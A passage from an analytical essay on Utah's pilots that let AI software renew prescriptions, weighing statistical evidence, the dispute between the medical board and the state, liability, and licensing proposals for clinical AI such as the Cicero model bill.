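Even a perfect record in Doctronic's first stage would leave a fair amount of doubt. Software that made a harmful error in 1.2% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 250 cases without one, and at that rate it would make 1,200 harmful errors in 100,000 renewals. To rule out error rates above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the state would need about 30,000 cases without a harmful error.

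These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error and that all cases are alike. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in *JAMA Health Forum*, the pilot began with 192 drugs, so 250 patients with one drug each would average little more than one patient per drug. The list includes both cetirizine, for hay fever, and flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms. A hundred uneventful renewals of cetirizine would provide almost no evidence about renewals of flecainide.

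Nolla reportedly also has to finish its review stage without missing a single "hard stop", a fact such as pregnancy that means the software must not prescribe. This condition tests the software only on patients who have such a fact to report. If ten of the first 100 patients do and the software stops for all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Planted cases would help here too, because a company can test its software on thousands of invented patients with hard stops before the software treats a real one.

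### The medical board and the state

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had begun, and in a letter of 20 April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that every refill calls for a fresh clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects, may have started another drug or may need a different dose. Without that decision, it argued, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also wanted medical professionals to review all such proposals in advance.

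The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the software has to ask about side effects and interactions and refer complicated cases to a doctor. It also noted that the board's role is advisory. The state's main reason for refusing was that a licensed physician still reviewed every decision, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

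That reply depends on how well the physician's review catches errors, and the state had published no catch rate. Officials said that disagreements between the AI and the physician would get further analysis, but this would not reveal errors that both missed. They also invited the board to look at concordance rates, which cannot show how well the review works either.

The board was right to object that it had no say, and the state has since changed its practice. The state formed a joint working group with the board and, according to HealthDay, dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list. Nolla met the board before its pilot began, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions. The board's clinical argument is harder to judge, because the board describes what a refill should involve, while according to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without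 any contact with the patient. If so, a program that asks eight sets of questions may be more thorough than the care it replaces.

### What the agreements leave unchanged

Doctronic's agreement suspends enforcement of certain state licensing and telehealth rules. Privacy and disclosure laws still apply in full, and injured patients keep all their legal remedies. The company must protect the state against claims arising from the pilot. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello has pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm. The state's slides mention later changes to those terms meant to clarify liability.

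Federal law also still applies, including the rule that a prescription drug requires a licensed practitioner's prescription. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. But the agency could decide to act later, and Doctronic's executives would not tell a reporter whether they had sought its permission.

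The pilots have not removed the professional's name either. Under Doctronic's agreement, the state will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI authorises, as long as that clinician has no direct contact with the patient. This role is almost entirely nominal, since its legal protection depends on staying away from the patient. The protection covers only professional discipline, so a patient could still try to sue the named clinician. Nolla's prescriptions also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them.

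Doctronic does have to tell patients at the start that they are dealing with AI, and pharmacists see that an AI issued the renewal. This is far more candid than the invented clinic's queue. Replacing the clinician's name with the company's would be more candid still, but would probably require a change in the law.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a device that decides without a clinician whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices anything, and many patients skip their yearly eye examination. With IDx-DR, a member of staff at an ordinary clinic photographs the back of each eye, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

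Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company, and his colleagues tested IDx-DR on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. They compared its results with those of a specialist reading centre that used more detailed images. The device found 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those who did not. These figures are not spectacular, and a patient whom the device wrongly clears may wait a year for another test. But the figures measure accuracy against an independent standard, unlike Utah's concordance rates.

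The company also accepted the consequences of removing the doctor. Abràmoff has argued that the maker of an autonomous AI should be liable for harm it causes when a clinic uses it properly and for its approved purpose, and his company took out malpractice insurance. The clinic remains responsible for what it controls, such as making sure a patient with a bad result gets an appointment, but its family doctors don't have to claim they checked photographs they aren't trained to read.

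However, the device had a much easier task than Doctronic's software, because it answers one question from one kind of image. Whether to renew a prescription can depend on a letter from another hospital, and no reading centre can supply the right answer in such a case.

### Price's proposal

Nicholson Price wants regulators to test more medical AI on the assumption that no expert will check it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his argument that most clinicians lack the time or knowledge to evaluate medical AI, so rules that depend on them give less protection than they appear to. While clinicians are still involved, Price would give them limited, clearly defined roles, with training and support. In the longer term, he would have developers test their products with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts audit random samples once the products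 are in use.

His strongest practical argument is that requiring developers to show that their programs work alone would make those programs usable in places with few experts. A clinic without a specialist has little use for a program that is safe only when a specialist watches it.

One of Price's examples also shows how difficult the testing would be. An algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays did well at the hospital where its developers built it, but failed at others because it had learned to recognise features of that hospital. A single trial would not have revealed this, and local clinicians might not have noticed it, but a random audit at each hospital probably would have revealed it. His proposal therefore makes more sense with audits at every site, and small clinics will need someone else to pay for them.

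### Licences for software

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues have proposed licensing clinical AI somewhat as states license doctors. The software would have to pass tests before treating anyone, work within a defined scope, and remain under supervision that can loosen if it performs well. Bressman told the Associated Press that Utah is already "giving something that is not human a medical license" (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, AP report on ABC News, 2026). He does not oppose AI prescribing, but wants standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Utah's slides list a similar idea among the state's long-term options, in which the FDA would evaluate the AI's training and the state would monitor a "digital residency".

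Supporters argue that the FDA's existing process fits this software badly. An opinion article in STAT News (2026) describes device approval as a process for products that stay the same, whereas clinical AI keeps changing. A licence would let a regulator monitor the software continuously and suspend it everywhere at once if it started to fail.

The comparison with doctors has limits. Exams work for people partly because someone who can answer hard questions about kidneys can usually answer the easy ones, but a language model may fail on questions that no student would get wrong. A doctor is also the same person after a short course, while a company can replace its model overnight, so a licence would have to specify which changes require a new test. A residency would repeat the weakness of the Utah reviews if supervisors saw the AI's answer first.

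The Cicero Institute, a free-market think tank in Texas, has drafted a model bill, *The AI Medical Services Act*, that would license the company providing the AI. The licence required would depend on the patient's condition and on whether the software informs, advises, acts under supervision or acts alone. Software that gives advice about preventing disease would need no licence, while software that treats a critical condition without supervision would need the highest level. A company could start with a two-year provisional licence. It would need insurance comparable to malpractice cover and would have to tell patients when an AI is treating them.

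Licensing the company has an advantage over naming a clinician who never sees the patient, because it puts the duty on an organisation that can repair the software. But other parts of the bill favour the companies. It would cap damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, when there is the least evidence of safety. The governor could dismiss any of the board's 11 members at any time without a reason. Any rule restricting what AI may do would need a two-thirds majority, so four members could block it. The regulator would also have to presume that a service is allowed unless somebody has identified a specific risk, which puts the burden of proof in the wrong place for software whose errors are rare and often silent.

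### Keeping the human, and getting care at all

Many doctors' and nurses' organisations want the law to keep requiring a human. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, objected to Utah's plan because a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It wants a physician to review each renewal at the time and be accountable for it. John Whyte of the American Medical Association doubts that AI working alone can meet the high standards he would apply to it.

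Nurses also worry that their employers will use software to overrule them. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in 2024. Among those whose employers used software to score how ill patients were, about two thirds said the scores differed from their own assessments. A union's survey may attract nurses who already distrust the software, but they are describing patients they have assessed in person. A legal requirement for human oversight also gives nurses a reason to insist that hospitals employ enough staff.

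Supporters of AI care answer that these organisations compare it with a careful doctor, whom many patients cannot see. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large Utah hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. Doctronic's proposal states that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. If nobody answers a patient's request for more blood pressure tablets, she can run out and have a stroke, and the record of how it happened will include neither an AI nor a doctor's signature.

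Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from obstacles to getting a prescription. Those obstacles include the price of the drug, which a faster renewal does not change. After about three months, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

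Both sides have a point, and which remedy is better depends on what happens to patients who are refused the service. Utah could find out by offering AI renewals to a random half of the patients who apply, leaving the rest with their usual care, and comparing missed doses, hospital admissions and harmful renewals. If the AI group did clearly better, requiring a doctor's signature would be hard to defend on safety grounds. The professional organisations could still argue that patients deserve a person who will answer for the decision, but a nominal reviewer doesn't provide that accountability either.

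### Which tasks suit which remedy

Better review suits tasks where the professional has information the software lacks and a fair chance of using it. Letting the software act without review suits narrow tasks where somebody can check its answers against an independent standard and its mistakes are mild or are discovered quickly.

| Task | Better remedy | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Visit note, signed by the doctor who was there | Effective review | Catch rate for planted false statements |
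| Diagnosis that depends on examining the patient | Effective review, with the doctor's judgement recorded first | Catch and wrong-override rates for each kind of error |
| Renewal that depends on blood tests, such as lisinopril | Effective review until the software reliably obtains the results | Catch rate for planted abnormal or missing results |
| Renewal of a low-risk drug, such as cetirizine | Withdrawal | Thousands of independently judged cases and a count of harms |
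| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Withdrawal | A trial against a reference standard at several sites, then audits |

Acne creams probably belong with the low-risk renewals. Nolla's software does make a diagnosis, though, and its first 100 patients will reveal little about rare errors. Renewals as a whole don't fit in either group, so a state should decide drug by drug. August AI, another company with a new Utah pilot, will start with lower-risk drugs, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

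A task can also move from one group to the other. Suppose a test with planted errors shows that doctors catch almost none of them. If an independent trial also shows that the software rarely makes mistakes, the state should let the doctors stop signing and make the company responsible for the results. If nobody has tested the software on its own, the clinic has no good grounds for using it on that task, and its physician should go back to writing the renewals herself.
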